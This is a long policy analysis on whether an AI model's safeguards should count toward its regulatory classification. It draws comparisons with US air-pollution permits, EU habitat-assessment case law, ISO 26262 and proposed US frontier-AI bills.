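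The definition also covered models that someone could easily modify to perform well at those tasks, which includes models whose unlearning a little retraining can reverse. It probably didn't cover a model that would need a lot of scarce data to become dangerous, although the order left "easily" undefined. The main distinction was in a single sentence of the definition, whereas the EU left it to non-binding guidelines.

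California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have exempted developers from most of its duties if their model lacked a "hazardous capability", such as the ability to help cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. By June 2024, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million.

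Legislators revised the exemption several times. Early drafts told developers to determine before training whether they could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The April text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) renamed this a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. In June, legislators relaxed the standard of proof to "reasonable assurance", which the bill distinguished from full or practical certainty.

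Every draft required the developer to allow a reasonable margin for safety and to consider what the model could do after later modification. In the June text, the California Legislature defined modification to include further training, access to tools or data, and the removal of safeguards. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it.

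Under this test, output filters and refusal training would not have qualified a model for the exemption, and unlearning would have helped only if it survived retraining. Data filtering could have qualified, but testers would have had to consider what the model could do when given relevant papers, and filtering worked poorly in that situation in *Deep Ignorance*. The bill did not clearly limit how much retraining a developer had to allow for. In *Thoughts on SB 1047*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested counting any modification that used less than 25% of the original computation and cost. For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, 25% of the computation would be about 137 billion tokens of further training, roughly 450 times as much as the team tried.

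A developer could claim the exemption before training if its model would be no more capable than one that was already exempt, or than a smaller model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. Otherwise it had to train the model under the bill's precautions and test it, and could claim the exemption if it found nothing dangerous. This avoided the circularity of exempting models for their safeguards, because the precautions required during training were not part of the test for release. But the developer decided for itself whether its model qualified, and only had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury.

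A California Assembly committee removed the exemption in June 2024. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes it as confusing to ask developers to assess a model that didn't exist yet. It quotes the state's Chamber of Commerce, which called this a "catch-22" because a developer had to train the model to find out whether it qualified for the exemption, but could not train it until it knew. This objection is based on a misreading of the June text, which allowed a developer to train without an exemption as long as it took the required precautions.

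The committee also thought it made little sense to exempt some models from a bill based on the premise that all models above the threshold are inherently risky. This reason is weak if the threshold is only a rough guide to danger, because some models above it will be harmless. A better reason would have been that developers judged their own models and that an exemption ended most of their duties at once, including the duty to protect the weights from theft.

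Greenblatt criticised removing the exemption because he thought it would raise the cost of compliance without making anyone safer. He had expected the first models above 10^26 FLOP to lack hazardous capabilities, so that exemptions would be common. Perhaps three leading developers would have had to show from scratch that their models lacked these capabilities, and the rest could have pointed to a stronger model that was already exempt. Without the exemption, a developer could still argue that a weak model needed few precautions, but this would take more work, and the developer could no longer settle the matter before training. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, likewise wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the exemption had dealt very well with harmless models above the threshold.

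Greenblatt is right that the exemption would have exempted weak models at little risk, provided that developers tested them properly. He worried about the testing too, and asked what would happen to a chain of exemptions if a court overturned the first one. The benefit would also be smaller today. In 2024 it was plausible that most models above 10^26 FLOP would be harmless. By late 2026 leading models could write working attacks on widely used software, so their developers would struggle to rule out a hazardous capability. The exemption would mainly help companies whose expensive models were far less capable than the leading ones.

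President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 uses a narrower test. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop classified benchmarks of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The order does not list training computation as a criterion. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order rules out using this process to create mandatory licensing.

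Removing one field of knowledge could matter much more under this test than in the EU. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 90.5% with its security data and 81% without it. If the threshold were 85% on a test like Moonshot's, only the first version would be a covered model, although the two are almost equally dangerous. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered.

Like Annex XIII, the order does not specify whether testers should get past a model's refusals before they score it. CAISI's work on Kimi K3 suggests that government testers know to set safeguards aside, but the benchmarks are classified, so outside researchers cannot easily check whether testers do so.

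## How environmental and vehicle-safety rules met the same problem

Regulators and engineers had to decide whether precautions should affect classification long before anyone regulated AI. Under US air-pollution law, regulators take a factory's pollution controls into account when deciding how strictly to regulate it, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has struggled with the results for thirty years. Precautions don't affect classification under EU nature law or the main car-safety standard, but they can under EU rules on environmental impact assessment.

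### Potential to emit and the ten-ton threshold

Section 112 of the US Clean Air Act covers hazardous air pollutants, which can cause cancer or other serious harm and include benzene and mercury. A plant is a "major source" if it emits, or has the potential to emit, at least 10 tons a year of any one of these pollutants or 25 tons of any combination. Every other plant is an "area source". Major sources must meet standards based on the "maximum achievable control technology" (MACT), which limit their emissions to roughly the level of the cleanest plants in their industry. Area sources usually face weaker standards, and in some industries none at all.

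A plant's potential to emit is the most it could release under its physical and operational design, so a plant cannot leave the class just by having a slow year. But the Act requires regulators to calculate this potential "considering controls". Under the definition in the EPA's *Review of Final Rule Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources* (2024), pollution-control equipment and limits on operating hours count as part of the plant's design if they are enforceable.

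Suppose a furniture factory's spray line would release 40 tons of toluene, a solvent, if it ran without controls for all 8,760 hours of the year. The factory's potential to emit is 40 tons, so it is a major source. If it accepts a permit that requires it to burn off 80% of the vapour, its potential to emit falls to 8 tons. It becomes a "synthetic minor" source, one that is below the threshold only because of an enforceable restriction. Limiting the line to 2,000 operating hours a year instead would reduce the figure to about 9.1 tons. If the factory replaced the line with equipment that could never release more than 8 tons, it would be a "true" minor source and would need no restriction.

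A plant's promise to run the burner would not be enough. In *National Mining Association v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court agreed that the EPA could disregard controls that are "only chimeras", but told it to explain why it counted only limits that the federal government could enforce. According to the EPA's *Review of Final Rule Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources* (2023), the agency has since accepted state limits too, if they are enforceable in practice. The permit must state an accurate limit, the equipment it covers, the period over which it applies, and how the plant will show compliance.

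American law therefore gives plants the credit that the European Commission refuses to give AI providers. This is not circular if a plant accepts its limit before the strict standard applies, because nobody has yet forced it to install the controls. The difficulty arises when the plant is below the threshold because it complied with the standard.

### "Once in, always in"

*Potential to Emit for MACT Standards* (Seitz, 1995), a memorandum by the director of the EPA's air-quality planning office, describes a plant with potential emissions of 100 tons a year. The standard for its industry requires a 99% cut, which brings them down to 1 ton. If the plant could then become an area source by accepting a limit just below the 10-ton threshold, it could let its emissions rise almost tenfold.

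With a limit of 9.9 tons, the plant would need to remove only 90.1% of its pollution. Its permit would hold it just below the threshold, so it would not keep moving in and out of the class as the AI model did in the earlier example with A, B and T. But the enforceable limit would still allow much of the reduction to be lost.

Seitz's answer became known as "once in, always in". A plant could avoid a standard by accepting limits before its first compliance date. A plant that was still a major source on that date had to comply permanently, even if its emissions later fell. Seitz argued that plants could otherwise "backslide" and the public would lose the reductions Congress had ordered.

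The policy applied to each standard separately, so it was less severe than its name suggests. Seitz gave the example of a plant that emits 30 tons from degreasing metal parts and 5 tons from coating them. A degreasing standard cuts the 30 tons to 3, so the plant's total falls to 8. The plant must keep complying with that standard, but it counts as an area source under a later coating standard. Controls that one rule required could thus keep a plant out of another. The exemption isn't circular, because the degreasing standard still requires the controls that produced it.

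The main complaint was that the policy also applied to plants that had changed permanently. A factory that replaced its solvent-based paint with a harmless one would still have to comply with the standard for major sources. Companies told the EPA in 2007 that this discouraged them from finding cleaner methods, since success would not reduce their obligations. The complaint was reasonable, and it supports exempting true minor sources from the standard. It is a much weaker argument for exempting a plant that has the same equipment as before and wants to run its burner at a lower temperature.

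### Five changes of position

The EPA proposed changes to the policy in 2003 and 2007 without settling the matter, then reversed it in 2018. The rules for a plant already complying with a MACT standard have since changed several times.

| From | What the plant could do |
|---|---|
| May 1995 | Nothing. It had to comply with the standard permanently |
| January 2018 | Leave at any time by accepting enforceable limits below 10 and 25 tons |
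| January 2021 | The same, now under a binding regulation |
| September 2024 | The same, except under standards that the EPA relies on to control seven persistent pollutants, including mercury |
| June 2025 | Leave at any time, as in 2021 |

William Wehrum, who then ran the EPA's air office, made the 2018 change in another memorandum. EPA (2018) announced in its official notice that a plant which limited its potential emissions in this way would no longer be subject to the requirements for major sources. The EPA's *Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources Under Section 112* (2020) gives the full legal argument. Congress defined major sources by the amount they emit and did not mention a deadline, although it used dates elsewhere in the same section to separate new plants from existing ones. The agency concluded that it had no authority to add a deadline.

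The agency also denied that it was opening a loophole. It reasoned that whether a plant is a major source is the "threshold question" and that the plant's duties follow from the answer, so those duties cannot determine which plants are major. The European Commission also puts classification before duties for AI models, but it reaches the opposite result because the AI Act defines systemic risk by reference to capabilities, whereas regulators must consider controls under the Clean Air Act's definition of a major source.

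The EPA's best practical argument was about timing. Under the 1995 policy, a plant could avoid the standard by accepting a limit of 9.9 tons the day before its compliance date, but not the day after, even though it would emit 9.9 tons either way. Seitz's policy prevented an increase from 1 ton to 9.9, yet it accepted 9.9 tons from any plant that applied early enough. This is a fair criticism of the deadline. It also shows a weakness in counting controls at all, since a plant can do just enough to get below the threshold and avoid a standard that would have required much more.

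In 2023, under President Biden, the EPA proposed that a plant could still reclassify, but only if its new limits kept emissions at or below what the old standard allowed. The plant could keep its existing controls, use methods that the standard set out for reclassifying plants, or persuade the permitting authority that different controls would work as well. The federal government and members of the public would have been able to enforce the limits in court. True minor sources would have been exempt from these conditions, although the EPA asked for comments on whether that distinction made sense.

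The agency justified this with the phrase "considering controls", arguing that a limit is not an effective control if it lets a plant emit more than the plant did under the standard it is escaping. MM2A Coalition (2023), a group representing affected companies, replied that the phrase only tells regulators how to calculate a plant's emissions, and accused the agency of unfairly changing the test. The companies had the stronger argument about the wording. If Congress set the threshold at 10 tons, it is hard to read "considering controls" as setting a threshold of 1 ton for plants that used to emit more than 10. The agency itself had concluded in 2020 that the Act ruled out such conditions.

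The final rule of September 2024 was much narrower. The EPA had a separate duty to regulate the sources of 90% of emissions of seven pollutants that persist in the environment and build up in living things. The rule covered only the standards the EPA had used to meet that duty. A plant under one of those standards had to keep complying even if it became an area source. The EPA left the wider conditions for further study.

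Congress then voided the 2024 rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it overturn recent regulations, and President Trump signed the resolution on 20 June 2025. The agency restored the 2020 text on 2 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The Act also bars future administrations from issuing substantially the same rule again without new legislation. A plant can now leave a standard by using the controls that the standard required, and federal law does not require it to keep its emissions at the old level.

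### How much pollution returned

Whether plants did backslide is disputed, and the evidence is weaker than either side suggests. For the 2020 rule, *Review of Reclassification Actions* (Torres, 2020) examined the 69 plants that the EPA knew had reclassified, or were doing so, between January 2018 and February 2020. Permits required 68 of them to keep the methods they had used to comply with the old standard. The remaining plant might increase its emissions.

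The industry coalition cites this result as proof that the fear of backsliding is hypothetical. But Torres reviewed permits and did not measure emissions before and after. She had no national emissions inventory figures for 11 of the 69 plants, and could not tell whether the 69 were typical of plants that would leave later. The plants also left while the policy was new and contested, when state officials had good reason to be careful.

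Two features of the group made increases less likely. About two-thirds were coating businesses such as furniture makers and boatyards, and many such plants comply by using paints and resins with little or no hazardous content. The EPA's specialists thought these plants were very unlikely to switch back, since they had already changed their processes and other rules restricted the older products. Torres also separated "adjustable" controls, which account for most of the risk of backsliding, from the rest. A fabric filter either catches dust or doesn't, but an operator can run a vapour burner at a lower temperature, which may destroy less of the pollutant.

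The result for the 68 plants is good evidence that relief can work when a permit requires plants to keep their controls. These plants were not free to drop the controls, so the result is weak evidence that plants would keep them voluntarily. Industry used the figure to argue against making such permit conditions compulsory, although the figure is due in large part to state permits that already contained them.

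The EPA also estimated the wider effect of its 2020 rule across 72 industrial categories and found that emissions would not rise in 65 of them. In the other seven, some plants could pollute more if they reclassified and their permits let them turn down adjustable controls. These plants made up about 3.1% of those the EPA could analyse. The EPA expected the rule to save companies and states about $90.6 million a year, mostly in paperwork.

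Earthjustice (2023), writing with five other environmental groups, pointed out that the agency's own analysis allowed for well over 1,000 tons a year of extra emissions. A small percentage of plants could produce that much. A reclassified plant must stay below 25 tons in total, so adding 1,000 tons would take more than 40 plants going from almost nothing to the limit, or more plants with smaller increases. The groups expected the long-term increase to be much bigger as equipment aged and companies stopped maintaining it.

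Fewer plants reclassified than the EPA had predicted. The MM2A Coalition quotes a footnote in the 2023 proposal that put the number 90% below the 2020 estimate. If extra emissions fell in proportion, they would be somewhat over 100 tons a year, but the plants that reclassified may not have been typical. The total number is also uncertain, because some plants reclassified without sending the required notice and so were missing from the EPA's 2023 list. Earthjustice counted nearly 80 plants on that list in areas that the government classed as disadvantaged, and nearly 70 more next to such areas, so the list had well over a hundred entries.

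Critics of the permits complained that some had weaker monitoring and reporting requirements than the old standard. Torres answered that monitoring does not change emissions, and that a plant using the same controls as before should pollute no more than before. That is true while the controls work, but monitoring is how the operator and the regulator find out if a burner deteriorates. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA Decision Increases Hazardous Air Pollution Risk* asks how the EPA or the public would know that a reclassified plant had begun to emit more. The low number of confirmed increases is less reassuring if plants are monitored less closely.

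### People Over Wind and the screening stage

The EU's Habitats Directive protects a network of nature sites by requiring an "appropriate assessment" of any plan or project likely to have a significant effect on one of them. A national authority first screens the project to decide whether it needs this assessment. If it does, experts study the effects in detail. The authority can then approve the project only if it is certain that the site's integrity will not suffer, or if the project serves an overriding public interest and has no alternative.

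In *People Over Wind* (C-323/17, 2018), the EU Court of Justice had to decide whether protective measures could spare a project the full "appropriate assessment". Coillte, an Irish state-owned forestry company, planned to lay a cable connecting a wind farm to the grid. The work could release silt into rivers that are home to the very rare Nore pearl mussel. Coillte's consultants concluded at the screening stage that the project did not need the assessment, partly because its design included measures to keep silt out of the water. An environmental group and a campaigner, Peter Sweetman, challenged that conclusion in the Irish High Court, which referred the question to the EU court.

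The Court held that authorities screening a project may not consider measures intended to avoid or reduce harm to the site. It reasoned that a developer who needs such measures has in effect accepted that the project would probably affect the site without them, which is what makes an assessment necessary. Experts analyse whether the measures will work during the assessment, so a developer who could skip it by promising good measures could also avoid having that promise checked. The Court added that the public has a right to take part in the procedure and has less opportunity to do so during screening.

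The European Commission takes much the same position on AI providers' mitigations. The silt measures could still have led to approval of Coillte's cable. A project therefore benefits considerably from excellent protection, but only after someone has checked the protection.

English judges had taken a different view. In *Hart District Council v Secretary of State* (2008), which concerned new homes near protected heathland, Mr Justice Sullivan allowed the authority to consider protective measures included in the project. He thought the law should encourage developers to include them as early as possible. Ignoring such measures can also seem artificial, because the authority must imagine a project that nobody intends to build. Critics of *People Over Wind* made the same points and warned of more paperwork for projects whose protection was simple and reliable.

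The worry about extra burdens proved partly right in England, but the burden came unexpectedly from national planning policy, which withheld its presumption in favour of sustainable development from any project that required an appropriate assessment. After the judgment, many more housing schemes needed an assessment, so even schemes that protected the site well lost the presumption. In 2019 the government restored the presumption for projects whose assessment had found that they would not harm the site. Ministers changed an excessive consequence of needing an assessment and left the screening test as it was.

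The judgment also left it hard to distinguish a protective measure from an ordinary part of the design. An engineer might route a cable away from a river to protect mussels or to save money. In *Eco Advocacy* (C-721/21, 2023), about housing in the Irish town of Trim, the Court allowed authorities to consider drainage features that remove pollutants, provided that the features are standard for projects of that type and would be included whatever their effect on the protected site.

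This argument would be weak if an AI provider used it to claim that refusal training is now a standard part of any leading model. The drains counted because the developer would have built them even without a protected site nearby, whereas providers train models to refuse dangerous requests largely because those requests are dangerous. Drains are also hard to remove once the houses are built, while Anthropic varies safeguards between versions of one model.

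### Why environmental impact assessment differs

The EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive lets national authorities consider a developer's safeguards when deciding whether some projects need an assessment. Certain large projects, such as major power stations and motorways, always need one. For many others, including wind farms and urban developments, authorities decide through thresholds or case by case. Since a 2014 amendment, a developer can describe features or measures that would "avoid or prevent" significant harm. If the authority then decides that no assessment is necessary, it must state which of these measures it relied on.

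A project's silt traps can therefore exempt it from an impact assessment but not from an appropriate assessment. Much of this difference comes from the wording of the two laws, but the different effects of the assessments help justify it. An impact assessment informs the authority, which can approve a harmful project after considering the results. An appropriate assessment can stop a project, so wrongly skipping it removes a legal barrier as well as a source of information.

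Even under the more lenient law, English judges have been wary of untested measures. *Gillespie v First Secretary of State* (2003) concerned planned housing on a contaminated former gasworks in London. The government did not ask for an impact assessment because it assumed that a planning condition requiring a clean-up would deal with the contamination. The Court of Appeal found this unlawful, because nobody yet knew how difficult the clean-up would be. Lord Justice Laws thought that remedial measures could justify skipping an assessment if their nature, availability and effectiveness were already well established and uncontroversial, but doubted that this would often be true of a complex development.

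That standard would admit a fence or a silt trap of a proven type. It would be very hard to meet with the safeguards on a leading AI model, because researchers keep finding new ways around them. Giving credit at the screening stage also has a weakness. The directive's duties to carry out protective measures and monitor significant effects apply to projects that have gone through an assessment. If a developer avoids the assessment by promising good measures, the public has to rely on planning conditions and other national law to make sure the developer carries them out.

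### How ISO 26262 rates a hazard

ISO 26262 is an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It is voluntary, though carmakers commonly require their suppliers to follow it. Engineers list what could go wrong with a system and give each hazardous event an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A for the least demanding to D for the most. The level determines how rigorously they must design and test the parts that prevent the event. For events that rate below A, the company's ordinary quality controls are enough.

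The rating combines severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that are likely to kill. Exposure runs from E1, for situations a driver almost never meets, to E4, for common ones. Controllability runs from C1, where nearly every driver could avoid the harm, to C3, where many could not. Each scale also has a zero, for events that need no ASIL. Adding the three numbers reproduces the standard's table. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gets no ASIL.

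Suppose an electric steering system could turn the wheels by itself at motorway speed. Someone could easily die (severity S3), drivers use motorways often (exposure E4), and few could correct the car in time (controllability C3). These scores total 10, so the event rates D. The engineers plan to add a monitor that detects a false steering command and cuts power to the motor within a fraction of a second. With the monitor working, almost any driver could keep control. If the engineers counted the monitor in the rating, controllability would improve to C1, the total would fall to 8, and the rating would fall to B.

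The engineers would then have to build the monitor only to level B, even though the car is safe enough for that rating only if the monitor works. For random hardware failures, the standard calls for fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation at level D, and recommends fewer than one in 10 million at level B. At those limits, a million cars each driven 300 hours a year, or 300 million hours in total, would have 3 dangerous failures a year under level D and 30 under level B.

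ISO 26262 prevents this by requiring engineers to rate the system without its internal safety mechanisms, including any they plan to add and any that earlier versions had. Engineers consider the monitor at the next step, when they decide how to meet the safety goal, and it has to satisfy the requirements of level D. The rule appeared in the first edition in 2011 and remained in the second in 2018. Companies still disagree about ratings, because severity, exposure and controllability all involve judgement, but the standard does not allow them to settle the disagreement by citing the monitor.

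The standard allows more credit for protection from outside the system. Engineers may consider an external measure, such as the car's separate stability control, if they can show that it will be available and is sufficiently independent. A fault in the steering system should not disable it, and its strength does not depend on the steering system's rating. The same distinction could apply to AI. Quick patching by server administrators is an external measure that an AI provider cannot switch off to save money. The provider's own output filter is more like the steering monitor.

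Engineers can also ease development requirements somewhat without changing the hazard's rating. They may divide a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts and develop each to level B, because both would have to fail before anyone was hurt. They label these parts B(D) to keep the original rating on record. If a later design removes one part, the label shows that the other was not designed to meet the level D requirement alone.

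### What carries over to AI

The American experience supports the worry about giving credit for required safeguards, but it weakens the claim that such credit always makes classification unstable, because an enforceable limit can keep a plant outside the class indefinitely. The plant can then emit up to that limit, so the public loses the much lower emissions that the strict standard had achieved. A regulator that wanted to exempt a well-protected AI model would have to tie the exemption to the level of protection that the strict standard achieves, as the EPA tried to do for emissions in 2023, and would need clear authority from the legislature.

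"Once in, always in" lasted for more than 22 years, but it was only a memorandum, and a later administration withdrew it with another one. The Commission's refusal to count mitigations in a rebuttal is also in non-binding guidance. The refusal has better support in the AI Act than Seitz's deadline had in the Clean Air Act, but a future Commission could replace the guidance more easily than it could amend the Act. If legislators want the refusal to last, they should put it in the definition of the class.

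Permanent classification carries over less well to AI models. A factory can stop being dangerous by changing the paint it uses, and a leading model can fall far behind newer ones. The EU's moving standard for capability already accounts for this, so no rule needs to bind a model forever.

The biggest difference is that an inspector can measure how much solvent comes out of a chimney. Regulators don't always do this, and Torres's 11 missing records show that even basic figures can be absent. Plants with burners often test them once, then record the temperature as a sign that they still work. But the link between temperature and how much solvent the burner destroys is stable, because the chemistry doesn't change and nobody is trying to get solvent past the burner.

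People try to get past an AI model's safeguards, and they learn from one another. Suppose testers send a model 3,000 dangerous requests and its filter blocks every one. If future requests resembled a random sample of those tests, standard statistics would give 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 would succeed. With 100,000 dangerous requests a year, up to about 100 might still get through. But once someone publishes a reliable new attack, later requests no longer resemble the tests, and the regulator can learn very little from the calculation.

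Annual totals also make sense for many pollutants but not for the worst AI harms. A factory that emits too much in March can run fewer hours in April and stay below 10 tons for the year, but a developer whose model is stolen can't offset the theft with good security in later months.

Regulators could still model an AI permit on an air permit, which names the equipment, the period and the method of checking. The AI permit could require a particular filter to screen every answer and require the provider to keep records proving that it did. An inspector could check those records about as easily as a burner's temperature log. The records would show that the filter was running, but the regulator would need skilled testers to try new attacks to find out how much harmful output it was blocking.

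## Designs that give partial credit for safeguards

Lawmakers could let AI models leave a strict regulatory class on certain conditions, as an air permit does for factories. They could also keep every capable model in the class but lighten its provider's duties, or permit a model's release only if it has good safeguards. Any of these approaches can reintroduce the original circularity in a new place, so it helps to decide first what a sound design has to achieve.

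### Four tests and a compliance bill

A coherent design has to pass four tests:

- Stability: the model's legal status stays the same once its safeguards are in place.
- Evidence: the regulator's evidence that the safeguards work does not come from duties that the design has waived.
- Return: if the provider drops a safeguard, the duties come back.
- Relief: the provider gains something worth having.

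An outright exemption for any model with low residual risk passes only the relief test, as the earlier numerical example showed. The same numbers apply to the designs below. The risk is 40 when the provider is free to choose its safeguards (A) and 4 when it complies (B), and the threshold is 10 (T).

To compare the relief in different designs, suppose full compliance costs the provider €100 million a year. Running the safeguards costs €60 million, and internal tests, external tests, incident reporting and other documentation cost €10 million each. These figures are invented, and the real shares will differ between companies. Under any sound design, a model that still needs its safeguards has to keep them, so relief can save the provider at most €40 million, and part of that pays for evidence about the safeguards.

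### Exemptions with conditions

A conditional exemption is closest to what the provider in the opening case asked for. The model leaves the class if the provider accepts enforceable terms, as a synthetic minor source does under American air-pollution law. The terms might require the provider to screen every answer, keep the weights secure, admit outside testers twice a year and report any failure. In exchange, the regulator waives the general documentation and the formal evaluations by the provider's own staff, which saves the provider €20 million.

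The model can stay outside the class at a risk of 4 because its status now depends on whether the provider complies with the terms. As with air permits, the regulator should base those terms on the protection that the duties achieved. Otherwise, the risk could gradually rise to 9.9.

The penalty for breaking the terms also has to be large enough to deter the provider. If the provider would save €20 million a year by switching off its screening program, and the regulator has a one-in-four chance of noticing within the year, the penalty has to exceed €80 million for compliance to be cheaper. EU fines can reach 3% of global turnover, so the Commission could threaten a fine of that size only against a provider with turnover of about €2.7 billion or more. For a smaller company, the regulator would have to check more often or threaten to take the model off the market.

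A model can also become more dangerous while its provider keeps every promise. Suppose the filter runs exactly as the permit describes, but someone publishes a way around it and the risk rises from 4 to 12. The permit therefore also needs a clause that ends the exemption if outside testers find that the filter no longer works. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had a similar clause, which covered changed circumstances as well as broken commitments.

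An expiry date does little on its own to prevent such surprises, because the model still moves in and out of the class, though on a fixed schedule. Suppose the regulator waives every duty for six months, and the provider must then spend one month in the class, with all its safeguards running, to qualify for another six-month waiver. Average risk over the seven months is (6 × 40 + 1 × 4) / 7, or about 35.

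Time-limited relief works better as part of a conditional exemption, because the duties return unless the provider shows that its safeguards still work, so a short-staffed regulator doesn't have to justify restoring them. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Voluntary Protection Programs similarly exempt workplaces with strong safety systems from routine inspections, but not from inspections after serious accidents or complaints. The agency re-evaluates these workplaces every three to five years.

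A three-year term would be far too long for an output filter. If the safeguards failed the day after an approval and nobody noticed until the next approval, a six-month term would allow 18 units of extra harm and a one-month term would allow 3. But if each renewal required €2 million of extra tests, monthly renewal would cost €24 million a year, more than the €20 million that the exemption saves. Renewal twice a year would cost €4 million and leave a worthwhile saving, as long as the regulator could end a term early when it learned of a failure.

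### The FRONTIER Act's fixed class

Lawmakers can keep a model in the regulated class but vary what its provider has to do, which avoids the question of whether the model should leave the class. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill from July 2026, does this to some extent. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released shortly before. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with state laws.

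The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It classifies them by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, while a "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Every covered developer must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit, and very large ones must undergo continuous assessment by an outside body.

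Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised the bill for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments" in a statement included in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). He wanted to spare smaller companies, but the rule also keeps a developer's status stable, because a developer cannot leave its tier by installing a filter.

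The U.S. House of Representatives text counts spending on security and evaluation as AI development spending, so safeguards can push a developer into a higher tier. A company with enough revenue that has spent $9.8 billion in three years would enter the top tier if it spent another $300 million on protecting its weights and testing its models. Few companies will be that close to the threshold, but one that is could face heavier duties because it spent more on safety. The drafters could fix this by leaving safety spending out of the total.

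The Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations to assess very large developers and judge whether they have achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Each organisation decides how often to report, based on the nature, severity and evolution of the risks, but must report at least every six months. A developer with strong safeguards might therefore face two reports a year, while a careless one faces twelve. In the example, halving the costs of testing and documentation would save the provider €15 million.

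This design passes the evidence test because the six-month minimum applies however safe the model seems. It also largely passes the return test, because an assessor who concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds must tell the government within seven days, and the department can order a new assessment at any time. The drawback of the relief is that an assessor who reports only twice a year may be slower to discover a failure.

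Scaling duties to residual risk fails if the duty to keep safeguards is scaled too. Suppose the law required a strong filter only while residual risk was at least 10. The risk would swing between 4 and 40 as before, because adding the filter would end the requirement and removing it would bring the requirement back. This would happen even though the model never left the regulated class. Scrutiny can vary with residual risk, but the duty to keep safeguards has to depend on what the model could do without them.

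The FRONTIER Act's standard leaves some room for this mistake. Under it, mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so there is no fixed threshold like T. If an assessor valued a model's benefits at 50 in the same units as its harm, the model would pass whether its risk was 4 or 40. The developer could then argue that it didn't need its filter. Assessors are also likely to estimate benefits generously when the developer supplies most of the information.

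Much therefore depends on the assessors, whom developers choose and presumably pay, though the bill requires them to be independent of the AI industry. The government must revoke the licence of an assessor whose verified models fail the standard, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This gives assessors a strong reason to report weaknesses. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because licensed assessors are immune from claims over catastrophic harm except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

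The power to raise the thresholds could also bring back the circularity. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires officials to set them so that they cover developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and exclude the others. If every developer in a tier had excellent safeguards, an official might decide that their activities no longer presented such a risk and raise the threshold for all of them. The bill's listed factors, such as cheaper training and inflation, weigh against this reading. Still, the drafters could rule it out in a few words, as President Biden's 2023 order did by covering dangerous models regardless of their technical safeguards.

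Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of an updated version of the bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill relies on independent verification organisations, lets the government block dangerous models and sets no binding federal safety standards. It does not override stronger state laws, whereas the July version would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Nothing in Hashim and colleagues' account suggests that safeguards now affect which developers the bill covers.

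### An emergency order that may end because it works

The emergency powers in the July bill are its closest match to the original problem. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and could define the restriction by whether particular safeguards are present. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary must state the conditions for lifting an order and lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed. A final order expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.

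Suppose the Secretary forbids a developer to offer its model to the public without an output filter. The developer installs one, and the risk falls from 40 to 4. If installing the filter was the condition for lifting the order, the Secretary has to lift it, and the order no longer requires the developer to keep the filter. If the Secretary keeps the order in place, it still expires after 90 days. To renew it, the Secretary would have to find that the model poses an imminent risk, even though it is now running safely.

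The Secretary could respond by finding that the model presents the risk when used without the filter, which would remain true while the filter was running. This reading is plausible because the bill lets orders refer to missing safeguards, but a developer could challenge it in court. It would be simpler to let the Secretary convert an expiring order into a lasting condition on the model's use.

Under the rest of the bill, a very large developer's assessor would still be watching. It would probably catch the problem, and it would have to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. A developer with a powerful model but less than $10 billion in development spending has no such assessor. It could remove the filter after the order ended, and the government might not find out until something went wrong.

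### Waiving paperwork and waiving audits

Regulators can also keep every safeguard duty and waive only some of the work of proving compliance. Some of the relief that the EU's Code of Practice gives to models "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one works this way.

Under Article 34 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that suffers a serious data breach normally has to tell the people affected, but it is excused if it had made the data unreadable to outsiders, for instance by encryption. The exemption applies only if the company had protected the particular data involved in the breach, so a company that encrypted its records last year and has since stopped does not qualify. A separate rule determines whether the company has to tell the regulator, and it has to keep an internal record of the breach in any case.

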